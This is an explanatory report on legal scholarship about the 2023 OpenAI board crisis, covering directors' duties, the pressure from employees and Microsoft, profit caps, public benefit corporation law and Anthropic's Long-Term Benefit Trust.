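# Corporate-law scholarship on the 2023 OpenAI board crisis and the governance of AI labs

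## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and what did its directors owe to whom?

OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several other technology investors announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research venture. In 2023 a nonprofit board still controlled it, and investors valued its business at more than $80 billion. On 17 November 2023 the board fired Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back and to replace most of the directors who had voted against him.

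Corporate lawyers took an interest because OpenAI had designed its structure to let its board do something like this. The founders wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, to benefit humanity as a whole, and they doubted that the profit motive would lead to that result. Anthropic, a rival founded by seven former OpenAI leaders, has a different structure with much the same aim. The scholarship on the crisis asks whether any such structure can hold a company to its stated mission when its investors and employees stand to make a great deal of money.

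### The structure in 2023

OpenAI, Inc., the parent organization, is a Delaware nonprofit corporation and a tax-exempt charity. Its board decided that gifts and grants would not pay for the research, so in 2019 it created for-profit subsidiaries that could take outside investment. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, by the tax and nonprofit law scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, traces the chain of control from the charity down through these companies.

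| Entity | Who held it | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc. | Nobody; the directors choose their own successors | Controlled everything below it |
| OpenAI GP LLC | OpenAI, Inc. | Managed the two for-profit companies for the charity |
| OpenAI LP | Employees and outside investors, with OpenAI GP LLC as general partner | Held the majority of the operating company |
| OpenAI LLC | OpenAI LP, with Microsoft as minority owner | Ran the business |

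The partnership later became a limited liability company (LLC), and many accounts call the operating company OpenAI Global, LLC. Control worked the same way throughout. OpenAI GP LLC was the general partner of one for-profit company and the manager of the other, so the charity's board could direct both, however much others had invested.

Microsoft had invested or committed about $13 billion by then. It had no board seat and no vote, which Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe as a departure from normal practice for a lead investor. Investors and employees had also accepted a cap on their returns. Payouts stopped at a set multiple of the original investment, as high as 100 times, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. In its agreement, the operating company advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". The board would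 decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licences did not cover technology beyond that point.

None of OpenAI's companies was a public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2023, although Anthropic already was. OpenAI's business became one in October 2025. A PBC is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. OpenAI's directors in 2023 had a simpler instruction, at least on paper, which was to put the mission before returns.

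### Care, loyalty and obedience

A fiduciary duty is a director's legal obligation to act with care and loyalty. The law firm Foley & Lardner, which analysed the crisis while OpenAI's internal review was still under way, explains that in Delaware the duty of care requires directors to inform themselves of the material facts before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held the directors of nonprofits to standards taken from the case law on ordinary companies.

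Nonprofit lawyers often add a duty of obedience, which ties directors to the charity's purpose. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, described the same idea to a jury in 2026 as fidelity to the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He was a paid expert for Musk, who had sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. Schizer said that a nonprofit board oversees the officers and that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of its most important jobs. If the board concludes that the chief executive is not advancing the mission, it may properly dismiss him.

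Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a board decision made with care, in good faith and without a conflict of interest. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, in the Harvard Law Review, explains that a charity has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties to its purposes, and usually only a fellow director or the state attorney general has standing to sue.

Investors probably had little hope of winning a lawsuit even at the level of the companies they had put money into. The partnership agreement required the business to put its tax-exempt purposes ahead of profit. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, told the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the operating company had also rewritten its fiduciary duties by contract to match the charity's. An investor who complained that the board had sacrificed returns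 to the mission would have been complaining about terms it had signed. That reading follows from the documents, but nobody put it to a court in November 2023.

A board that picks its own successors and answers to no shareholders can look past short-term profit, but this insulation also makes it hard to correct if it acts incompetently or misunderstands its mission (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024, *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*).

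### Five days in November

The charity had six directors when the crisis began. Three were executives: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three more directors had left earlier in the year, and the board had not replaced them. Removing Altman required four votes, so the three outsiders needed Sutskever to vote with them, and he did.

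The directors told Altman of his removal on a video call at about noon on Friday 17 November, minutes before they announced it publicly. Microsoft learned of it about one minute before the announcement. The board's public statement said that after a "deliberative review process" it had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered its work. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day.

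Investors and staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The board discussed it with him but failed to agree on terms, and on Sunday it replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming service Twitch. On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at the company. The same day OpenAI employees sent the board a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned, and about 745 of the 770 employees signed. The signatories included Murati and Sutskever, who wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the firing.

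Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle under which Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only director to remain from the old board. OpenAI confirmed this at the end of the month and added that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer on the board and that a committee of directors would oversee a review of what had happened.

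### What came out later

Taylor and Summers formed the committee and hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. No written report ever appeared, but OpenAI published a summary of a few paragraphs in March 2024. According to the summary, the board fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, and its public statement had described its reasons accurately. The board had acted within its "broad discretion", but it had moved fast, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer. His conduct "did not mandate removal". According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), Taylor told reporters that the review had also found that the old directors acted in good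 faith. Altman rejoined the board the same day, along with three new directors.

The summary's distinction between trust and safety is hard to maintain given the directors' own accounts. In May 2024 Toner said publicly that Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said that two executives had described psychological abuse to the directors and supplied screenshots. If she is right, the board's distrust of Altman extended to what he told it about safety.

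In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that Sutskever and others had compiled a dossier of about 70 pages at the board's request, which accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Sutskever had already described the dossier's origin under oath in October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, the outside directors asked him for supporting screenshots, and he sent them a 52-page memo about Altman by disappearing email. He wrote a separate memo about Brockman, which may explain some of the difference in length. He did not send the Altman memo to the full board because he had been having the discussions only with the outside directors. He kept it from Altman because he felt that Altman, if he learned of the discussions, would "find a way to make them disappear". He thought the appropriate action was to terminate Altman.

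Several of these people testified before a jury, live or on video, in the Musk trial in the spring of 2026. Toner said there was no single cause and described "a pattern of behavior" involving honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. McCauley said the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what the chief executive told them, and that the structure depended on management keeping the board informed. Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever said he had discussed removing Altman with Murati for a long time, and that Altman's conduct did not help any grand goal, including safe AGI, according to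 The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Altman rejected the portrayal of him as dishonest.

Four people who worked closely with Altman have now said under oath that they had come to distrust him, which makes it difficult to treat the 2023 statement as a pretext. The evidence for particular charges is weaker. Sutskever conceded in his deposition that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He had repeated claims about why Altman left the startup accelerator Y Combinator, and about Brockman's departure from the payments company Stripe, without checking them with anyone else. He had also written about whether the model GPT-4 Turbo went through OpenAI's internal safety review, and he now realised that he had known about this only secondhand. He said that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation", but the board did not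 investigate further.

### Could the end of the company serve the mission?

Some time after the firing, the executive team told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner said it would be consistent, and in even more direct terms. The employees quoted a version of her remark in their letter as proof that the board was unfit.

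Under charity law, the remark is more reasonable than it sounds. The directors owed their duties to the charity's purpose. If that purpose is a good outcome for humanity, then OpenAI's business is a means to it, and a director who believes the business has begun to threaten the purpose may have to give up the business. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Brockman saying that the true mission "isn't for OpenAI to build AGI" but for AGI to go well. Directors of an ordinary company would find this much harder to argue, because the shareholders' investment would disappear with the company.

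Whether letting OpenAI collapse could be consistent with the charity's purpose depends largely on which statement of that purpose one reads. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz quote a certificate of incorporation under which the charity exists to provide for the research, development and distribution of AI technology that will benefit the public. Not For Private Gain quotes articles under which it exists to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Another organisation could ensure that AGI benefits humanity even if OpenAI closed, but it is not easy to see how the charity could provide for research, development and distribution after letting its laboratory collapse.

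Another objection is that a charity's directors must protect its assets and keep it able to act. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz point out that even a board that chose to dissolve the charity or change its purposes would have to follow the bylaws and state law, which typically require notice to regulators, and that the assets would have to stay in charitable use. Federal tax law requires a charity that winds up to pass its remaining assets to another charity or to government. A walkout would have destroyed most of the value of the charity's largest holding without passing anything on, and the employees would have gone to Microsoft, where no charitable board would have supervised their work. Nonprofit specialists take the duty to protect assets seriously. In his testimony, Schizer criticised OpenAI's board for giving up value to Microsoft and others in 2023 and 2025 without properly assessing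 what it got in return. When OpenAI's lawyer replied that the charity's stake was now worth some $200 billion, Schizer said it could have been more.

Foley & Lardner doubted that the law let the board consider the interests of all humanity while excluding those of the subsidiary's investors and employees. That goes too far if it means that investors had an equal claim, since under their contracts they did not. It is sounder as a point about prudence, because a charity that needs scientists and capital to do its work cannot treat its employees and investors as irrelevant to its purpose.

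Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would fit the mission, but that it "definitely" did not in November 2023. That seems about right. The law probably allows directors to accept the loss of the business for the sake of the nonprofit's purpose, but they would need grounds for thinking that the business had come to endanger that purpose, and to have considered what would happen to the technology afterwards. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the board's decision did not arise from concerns about safety or the pace of development. If so, the board had a reason to replace the chief executive but not yet to give up the company.

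### The power to fire and the way the board used it

Almost nobody disputes that the directors could fire Altman. The bylaws let a majority remove any director by written consent, without prior warning or a formal meeting. Michael Peregrine, Robert Louthian and Charles Elson start from the same premise in *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, published on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog in January 2024. They write that the board is legally responsible for the business, that the chief executive acts as its delegate, however valuable he is, and that serious concern about his candour could be grounds for termination.

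The duty of care applies to how well the board used this power. The directors gave Altman no notice and no hearing. Sutskever's fear that Altman would smother the discussions partly explains the secrecy, but it also meant that nobody tested the memo against the people it described. Foley & Lardner thought that the board had taken cursory advice at best, and noted that Delaware courts tend to view directors favorably when they consult competent lawyers and bankers. WilmerHale did interview "advisors to the prior Board", so the directors had some. WilmerHale found that the board's stated reason was accurate, but the board gave no details, and Altman's supporters supplied their own explanations. As for succession, the first interim chief executive lasted two days and wanted Altman back. Two other executives reportedly turned the job down.

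Sutskever said in his deposition that the process was rushed, "because the board was inexperienced". He was one of the directors who made the decision, and he wanted the result.

A court might also have examined the directors' loyalty. Foley & Lardner saw no sign that any director stood to gain personally, unless the motive was to keep an "effective altruist" bloc in office. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI.) Fan and Nguyen are more suspicious, pointing to D'Angelo's chatbot platform Poe, which they regard as a competitor, and to Toner and McCauley's ties to effective altruism, whose funders had backed Anthropic. According to the deposition, Toner had published an article in October 2023 that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, and Sutskever had talked with Altman about asking her to leave the board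 and had supported the idea at least for a time. A hostile lawyer could have cited this as evidence of a disloyal motive, but it falls well short of proof, and the review, by Taylor's account, found that the board had acted in good faith.

Trautman and Foster take the harshest view of the board. *Sam Altman, OpenAI, and The Importance of Corporate Governance* (2025) calls the episode a self-inflicted crisis that nearly destroyed one of the country's most important technology companies. Their main complaint is about the board's composition. OpenAI arguably needed the most experienced board of any US corporation, and they find it "impossible to justify" that it did not recruit seasoned directors in the months before. They acknowledge that they rely chiefly on journalists' reporting and have a prior commitment to professional governance, but the vacancies on the board are a matter of record.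 Three more directors might have changed the vote, or the board might have reached the same decision after a proper inquiry.

Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz are more sympathetic to the directors. Drawing on their 2024 article "Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries", they argue that the press centred the story on Altman when it should have centred it on the charity and its purposes. They note that most of the directors who fired him had no stake in the for-profit companies. On their account, the directors seemed worried that they could no longer supervise Altman, and if so, they were acting responsibly, because a board that cannot tell whether management is serving the charity's purpose cannot do its duty. The three wrote before the review and long before the trial, when the directors' worry was less certain. Toner and McCauley's testimony has since provided considerable evidence of it.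 That evidence does not answer Trautman and Foster's argument about competence, because a board can be right about its duty and still carry it out badly.

The Columbia essay takes a position between the two. It argues that directors owe a duty to the charitable mission even when that mission is as amorphous as benefiting humankind, and that this vagueness requires more discipline from them. It leaves open whether destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. It is firmer about the reversal, arguing that a board should have the courage to undo a decision based on bad information, but will almost always lose credibility if it backs down mainly because of outside pressure.

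The old board legally kept its authority to the end. Altman testified at trial that the outgoing directors had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed their own replacements. Musk's lawyers had just confronted him with his earlier remark, quoted in California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*, that the board could legally fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work". He had called that a governance failure of its own.

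## Why did a board with full legal control lose to employees and Microsoft?

OpenAI's charity had no shareholders, and investors in its business could not vote out the charity's directors. Legal scholars nevertheless explain the board's defeat with a theory about shareholders. It describes "amoral drift", the tendency of companies to shed social commitments under market pressure.

### Amoral drift

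In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, the economists Hart and Zingales (2017) disagree with Milton Friedman, who held that companies should make money and leave good works to individuals and governments. They think many shareholders would give up some profit to avoid doing harm, and that a company can often avoid a harm more cheaply than its shareholders can repair it. In one of their examples, shareholders who worry about mass killings may achieve more if Walmart stops selling high-capacity gun magazines than if it pays them the profits to spend on gun control.

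In their model, a company can be "clean" or "dirty". The dirty company earns more but damages outsiders. Each shareholder gives that damage a weight between 0 and 1, and votes for the clean company if its profit exceeds the dirty company's profit minus the weighted damage. Suppose, as an illustration, that the clean company earns 100, the dirty one earns 110, and the damage is 30. A shareholder who gives the damage a weight of 0.5 subtracts 15 from 110, values the dirty company at 95, and votes for the clean one.

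People apply this weight only when they feel responsible for the outcome. Hart and Zingales assume that shareholders vote as if their own vote were decisive, so shareholders feel responsible for the result of a vote. In a takeover, a bidder offers more than the current share price because it plans to make the company dirty. A shareholder with a tiny stake knows that her decision to sell will almost certainly not change the outcome, so she doesn't feel responsible for the damage and considers only the price. If enough shareholders do the same, the company becomes dirty even though most of them would have voted to keep it clean.

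Directors who want to keep control anticipate this and make the company dirty themselves. Many also believe that the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value, so a company can become dirty without any bidder. A founder who wants to prevent this can write the commitment into the charter, issue shares with unequal votes, or install an entrenched board like a charitable foundation's. All of these take power away from ordinary shareholders, and OpenAI's structure took away about as much as a company can.

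### Superstakeholders

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in 2025, argues that preventing a takeover may have been the wrong problem to solve. OpenAI was a private company with no scattered shareholders for a bidder to approach. When a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for it in February 2025, Altman refused. The pressure in 2023 came from people OpenAI could not replace, who had been given a share of its profits.

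The chapter calls the employees and Microsoft superstakeholders, meaning employee groups or suppliers that hold a large stake in future profits and also provide something the company cannot do without. Ordinary shareholders have the stake, but they can only vote, sue or sell. Ordinary employees are hard to replace all at once, but they tend to want a cautious employer because they lose their jobs if a gamble fails. Equity gives employees a reason to favour the gamble, and AI developers had little fear of unemployment to deter them.

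OpenAI had little choice but to offer equity. Startups rarely have enough cash to pay scarce engineers what they could earn elsewhere, and banks are reluctant to lend to companies with such uncertain prospects, so the main thing a startup can offer is a share of future profits.

### What the employees stood to lose

When the board fired Altman, the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Employees had had few earlier chances to sell. The sale closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Ignoring dilution, a stake worth $1 million at the earlier valuation was worth about $2.8 million at the later one.

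The firing put this money in doubt. According to the chapter, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and were considering valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. This suggests the chapter overstates its case when it calls traditional shareholders a "virtually nonexistent threat". Thrive could not remove a director, but it could decline to buy, which would have left an employee with thousands or millions of dollars in unsold shares.

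Microsoft also promised a job to everyone at OpenAI, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, offered to match their pay if they joined Salesforce. Employees therefore risked little by signing the letter to the board. The share sale would probably go ahead if the threat worked, and they could take the job at Microsoft if it failed.

### Microsoft's leverage

Microsoft had three sources of leverage over OpenAI in November 2023. It was OpenAI's largest investor, its exclusive supplier of computing power, and the holder of an exclusive licence to its intellectual property. The licence excluded AGI and let OpenAI keep using its own technology. Earlier that year, Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

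Microsoft's computers and its licence to OpenAI's existing models made its job offers to OpenAI's staff more credible. If the staff had joined, Microsoft could probably have continued much of OpenAI's work itself. Microsoft also had its own reasons to end the crisis. Its shares fell by nearly three percent on news of Altman's firing, then rose to a record after it announced that it had hired him.

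The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began looking into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI on 8 December 2023 because it suspected that Microsoft's part in Altman's return showed a new degree of control. The CMA distinguishes between material influence over a company's policy, de facto control of that policy, and full legal control. If Microsoft had moved up a level, the CMA could have reviewed the change as a merger.

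The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (March 2025) concludes that Microsoft did not control OpenAI's commercial policy, although it had "a high level of material influence". The decision also finds that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, which Microsoft acknowledged. Agreements in 2019 and 2021 gave Microsoft the right to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never used the right, and the 2023 agreements dropped it.

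The decision is weaker evidence about November 2023 than it may appear, because the CMA assessed the partnership as it stood in 2025 and relied particularly on recent changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing power. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up part of its exclusivity in exchange for a right of first refusal on new capacity, and allowed OpenAI to build data centres with other partners. The CMA also stressed that it had not found the partnership free of competition concerns.

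Still, the distinction between influence and control fits the events of 2023 well. Microsoft did not know the board was about to fire Altman, which would be strange for a company in control. But it could make the decision very hard for the board to stand by.

### Formal and informal control

Gad Weiss, a fellow at New York University's law school, generalises the point in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026). He uses the term "aligned structuring" for ways of dividing control and profits in a startup that are meant to put the public interest before returns. He is sceptical that the idea could work in principle. He does not judge whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's version has worked, because two companies are too small a sample.

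His main reason is that board seats and votes are only part of control. Venture capitalists usually pay in stages, so a startup running out of money has to listen to them whether or not they have a majority. If an existing investor refuses to keep funding it, other investors take that as a bad sign. Large technology companies have similar power through computing capacity and data. Founders have it through their knowledge and reputation, and because staff and investors may follow them out. OpenAI was exposed in all these ways. The day after the firing, the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's latest $10 billion.

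Weiss uses a small example to show why even ideal guardians would sometimes give in. The guardians control a startup and care only about its product's value to society, which a safety feature would raise by 10. An investor threatens to shut the company down by withholding money unless it releases the product at once, without the feature. Closing the company is worth 0, so the guardians will give in if the product is worth more than 0 without the feature.

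| Value without the feature | Value with the feature | What the guardians do without the threat | What they do under the threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Release nothing | Release nothing | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Add the feature and release | Let the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Add the feature and release | Release without the feature | 10 |

In the last case, the guardians give in because a less safe product is still better for society than no product. Only people determined to minimise risk whatever the consequences would refuse, and Weiss thinks they would serve society badly too.

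OpenAI's directors were arguably in a worse position than these guardians. Closing the company in the example ends the project, but closing OpenAI in November 2023 would have moved the project to Microsoft, outside the charity's control. A director who thought that outcome dangerous had a reason to accept terms she would otherwise have refused. The comparison is loose, because the board was deciding about a chief executive rather than a product, but it shows that the directors could have given in without abandoning the mission.

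### Whether outside guardians can judge the risk

Weiss also doubts that outsiders would make better decisions even if they had real control. He distinguishes harm that managers cause because their interests conflict with society's from harm they cause by misjudging a risk. Removing a director's financial stake helps with conflicts of interest but doesn't improve her judgement.

Some risks take mainly technical skill to assess. Losing control of an AI system that aims nuclear missiles would obviously be catastrophic, but it takes an expert to estimate how likely that is. Knowledge of policy matters more for an AI system that picks songs, because the technology may be simple while its effects on culture are hard to foresee. Directors who know policy are easier to recruit than outsiders who know the company's technology as well as its founders, who have worked on it every day for years. Guardians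 who distrust the founders may even overrule correct advice. Weiss concludes that where the danger is mainly technical, founders who want to make money might protect the public better than guardians who do not.

The OpenAI case supports only part of this. McCauley testified that the structure relied on management to keep the board informed, which confirms that outside directors depend on insiders for information. But the directors complained that Altman did not tell them the truth. A founder's better knowledge protects the public only if he uses it for that purpose, and a board that cannot trust his reports has no good way to find out whether he does. The board also had some technical skill, since Sutskever sat on it.

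### What a cap on profits does

OpenAI's cap was supposed to send the excess to the nonprofit and also make investors and employees less inclined to put profit before safety. Weiss's objections are about the cap's effect on these incentives.

A cap on returns from shares matters little to an investor who expects to gain in other ways. Microsoft could profit from OpenAI by selling it cloud services and by building its models into Microsoft's own products. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture capital units in which only 11% put financial goals ahead of strategic ones, such as early access to technology. Corporate investors took part in deals that supplied 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI startups in 2023. People inside a company can also gain in other ways. Weiss points to press reports that OpenAI did business, or discussed doing business, with companies in which Altman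 held interests, including the fusion startup Helion.

The profit cap may also have been too high to matter to investors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calculates that a cap of 100 times Microsoft's $13 billion investment would be $1.3 trillion. That figure may be too large, since later investors had lower caps and Microsoft's first $1 billion was rumoured to have a cap of 20 times. But investors seem to have cared about the cap, because they reportedly made a 2024 funding round conditional on its removal.

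Weiss also objects that a cap changes the appetite for risk, sometimes in the wrong direction. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that shipping a product now is certain to return 80 times the investment, while waiting for safety work is equally likely to return 200 times or 20 times.

- Without a cap, waiting is worth (200 + 20) ÷ 2 = 110 on average, so an investor who cares only about expected returns prefers to wait.
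- With a cap of 100, the good outcome pays 100 instead of 200. Waiting is now worth (100 + 20) ÷ 2 = 60, and the investor prefers to ship.

The cap removes the reward for waiting but not the risk. In this example, any cap between 20 and 140 has the same effect. With a cap above 140, the investor prefers to wait, as she would without one. With a cap of 20 or less, she receives the same amount whatever happens, so even a slight concern for safety could determine her choice. Weiss finds the same pattern in his own example, where caps do the most harm when they are close to what the investor expects to earn.

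The result depends on safety work having the riskier return. If the hasty launch returned 200 or 20 and waiting returned a certain 80, a cap of 100 would make the investor prefer to wait. Weiss accepts that a cap low enough to matter helps where profit and the public interest conflict. His objection applies to safety measures that would also have been profitable for the company, and nobody has measured how common those are.

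### Did the board simply handle it badly?

A simpler alternative to the superstakeholder thesis is that the board lost because it gave no detailed reasons for firing Altman, had no lasting successor ready and left the public account to Altman's supporters. Microsoft's leaders at first expressed confidence in OpenAI after the firing, and the employees' letter came only after a weekend without a detailed explanation. The board did not need to keep all the staff, and it might have kept some by making its case on the Friday of the firing.

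*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cannot rule this out, and says it "can only speculate" about what happened. It gives evidence that employees had a great deal of money at stake, but none that they signed for that reason. They may have admired Altman, distrusted the directors or followed their colleagues. Toner later said that many feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. The chapter also suggests that the board misread the power of employees and Microsoft because it was far removed from daily operations, but this explanation also relies partly on the board's poor judgement.

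But the board's failure to give reasons cannot explain every signature on the employee letter. Sutskever and Murati knew the case against Altman far better than the public did, and both signed. By Monday the company was likely to collapse unless Altman returned, and that may have mattered more to them than whether the board had been right.

The two explanations fit together reasonably well. The board's silence helps explain why almost all the staff united against it, and the leverage of employees and Microsoft explains why the board could not withstand that opposition. Directors of an ordinary charity can handle a dismissal just as badly and keep their seats, because their staff cannot take the organisation's work to a rival within days. It is unknown whether OpenAI's board could have won with a better case and a willing successor.

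### Paying for safety

If equity turns employees and suppliers against the mission, a company could change how it pays them. The chapter discusses performance share units, which deliver more or fewer shares after about three years depending on results. An AI company could deliver fewer shares after accidents and more when it meets safety goals.

However, whoever measured safety would have great influence over everyone's pay. The chapter prefers an outside evaluator similar to Anthropic's trust, because a board that had itself drifted from the mission would be a poor choice. Experience with executive pay is discouraging, since a study the chapter cites found that executives nearly always meet the environmental and social targets their companies set. Three years is also too short a wait if the danger might appear decades later, but few engineers would accept a job that made them wait decades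 for their shares.

Alternatively, a company could borrow from investors who care about the mission and pay its staff in cash. The chapter describes two kinds of debt that would make it costly to abandon the mission. A company that issues corporate social responsibility bonds does not have to repay them if it meets its social goals. "Flexible low yield paper" is low-interest debt that converts into shares, diluting everyone else's holdings, if the founders give up the mission.

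Few investors would buy enough of either. A private company cannot sell such debt to the general public, and only some wealthy individuals and institutions will accept lower returns for a mission. Employees who doubt the dangers of AI could also leave for a competitor that pays in ordinary shares. A company that solved these problems would still need a supplier's computers, and the supplier could threaten to switch them off even if it were paid entirely in cash.

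## Would a public benefit corporation, or Anthropic's trust, have held better?

In 2023 the law gave OpenAI's charity complete control of the business, but its board still could not sustain its decision. Anthropic is instead a public benefit corporation (PBC), and a body of outside trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has the right to elect most of its directors. PBC status alone would probably have left OpenAI's directors weaker than they were, because a PBC's shareholders ordinarily elect its board and can remove it. A trust like Anthropic's might have helped them more.

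### What Delaware requires of a PBC's directors

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law imposes the balancing duty on a PBC's directors. The public benefit named in Anthropic's charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

The statute does not specify how much weight each interest gets. A director meets the duty if the decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This test is the business judgment rule in slightly different words. If a board delayed a new model for six months and lost billions in sales, a court would apply the same test as if the board had released the model at once. The rule therefore protects directors who favour the mission from angry investors, but gives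 equal protection to directors who favour profit.

Other provisions weaken the duty further. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Unless the charter says otherwise, a disinterested director who fails to strike a proper balance has not acted disloyally or in bad faith, so she would rarely have to pay damages. The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on the benefit it has promoted, but it has wide leeway in how it measures that benefit, as experts told Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

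### Who can sue

Members of the public cannot enforce the balance. Under section 365, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can bring the claim, and section 367 requires them to own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. For a company listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less.

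The exception matters a great deal at Anthropic, which listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so a 2% stake was worth about $35 billion. A $2 million stake was about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83. A small foundation or a rich former employee could now sue over the balance, which only a few very large investors could have done before the listing.

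Shareholders of a public benefit corporation would still have to meet the usual conditions for suing on a company's behalf, and then persuade a judge that no sensible person would have balanced profit and public benefit as the directors did. Most shareholders who could afford to sue are also more likely to complain that the company earned too little than that it did too little for humanity.

### Does the form change anything?

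Weiss argues that directors of ordinary corporations already have most of this latitude. A board that delays a model for more testing can say that an accident would ruin the company's reputation or bring on regulation, and the business judgment rule then protects the board. Directors can defend nearly any safety measure this way, as long as they don't announce that they are sacrificing shareholders' interests.

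In *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, decided in July 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors of traditional corporations must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization", while directors of a PBC must balance stockholders' wealth against other interests (Gadinis 2026, *Berkeley Law professor*). The difference matters most when somebody offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, who teaches law at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum, but he offered so much more than their advisers' valuation that, in Gadinis's view, refusing would have breached their duties. A PBC's directors could have weighed other interests against the price.

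So the form gives directors a defence against the takeover bids central to Hart and Zingales's theory of amoral drift. It may also help directors who wrongly believe that the law forbids them to consider anything but profit. Neither was the problem at OpenAI in November 2023, and Weiss's argument seems right for a crisis of that kind.

Anthropic accepted much of this in 2023, when it announced the trust. It explained that PBC status permits directors to consider the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. Only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, who often receive part of their pay in shares. These arrangements push a board towards the shareholders' financial interests, even if the charter allows it to consider other interests.

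### How the trust was designed

Anthropic created a different kind of shareholder by issuing a special class of shares, Class T, that only its trust can hold. These shares carry the right to elect and remove certain directors. The trust was to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed and the company raised more money. Anthropic promised it a majority within four years. The company phased in the trust's power because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untried structure, and because it thought a young company works better with fewer people to consult.

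Five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic cast the trust's votes. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees have chosen their own successors since then. They serve one-year terms. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trustees currently appoint trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, and a trustee may be reappointed any number of times.

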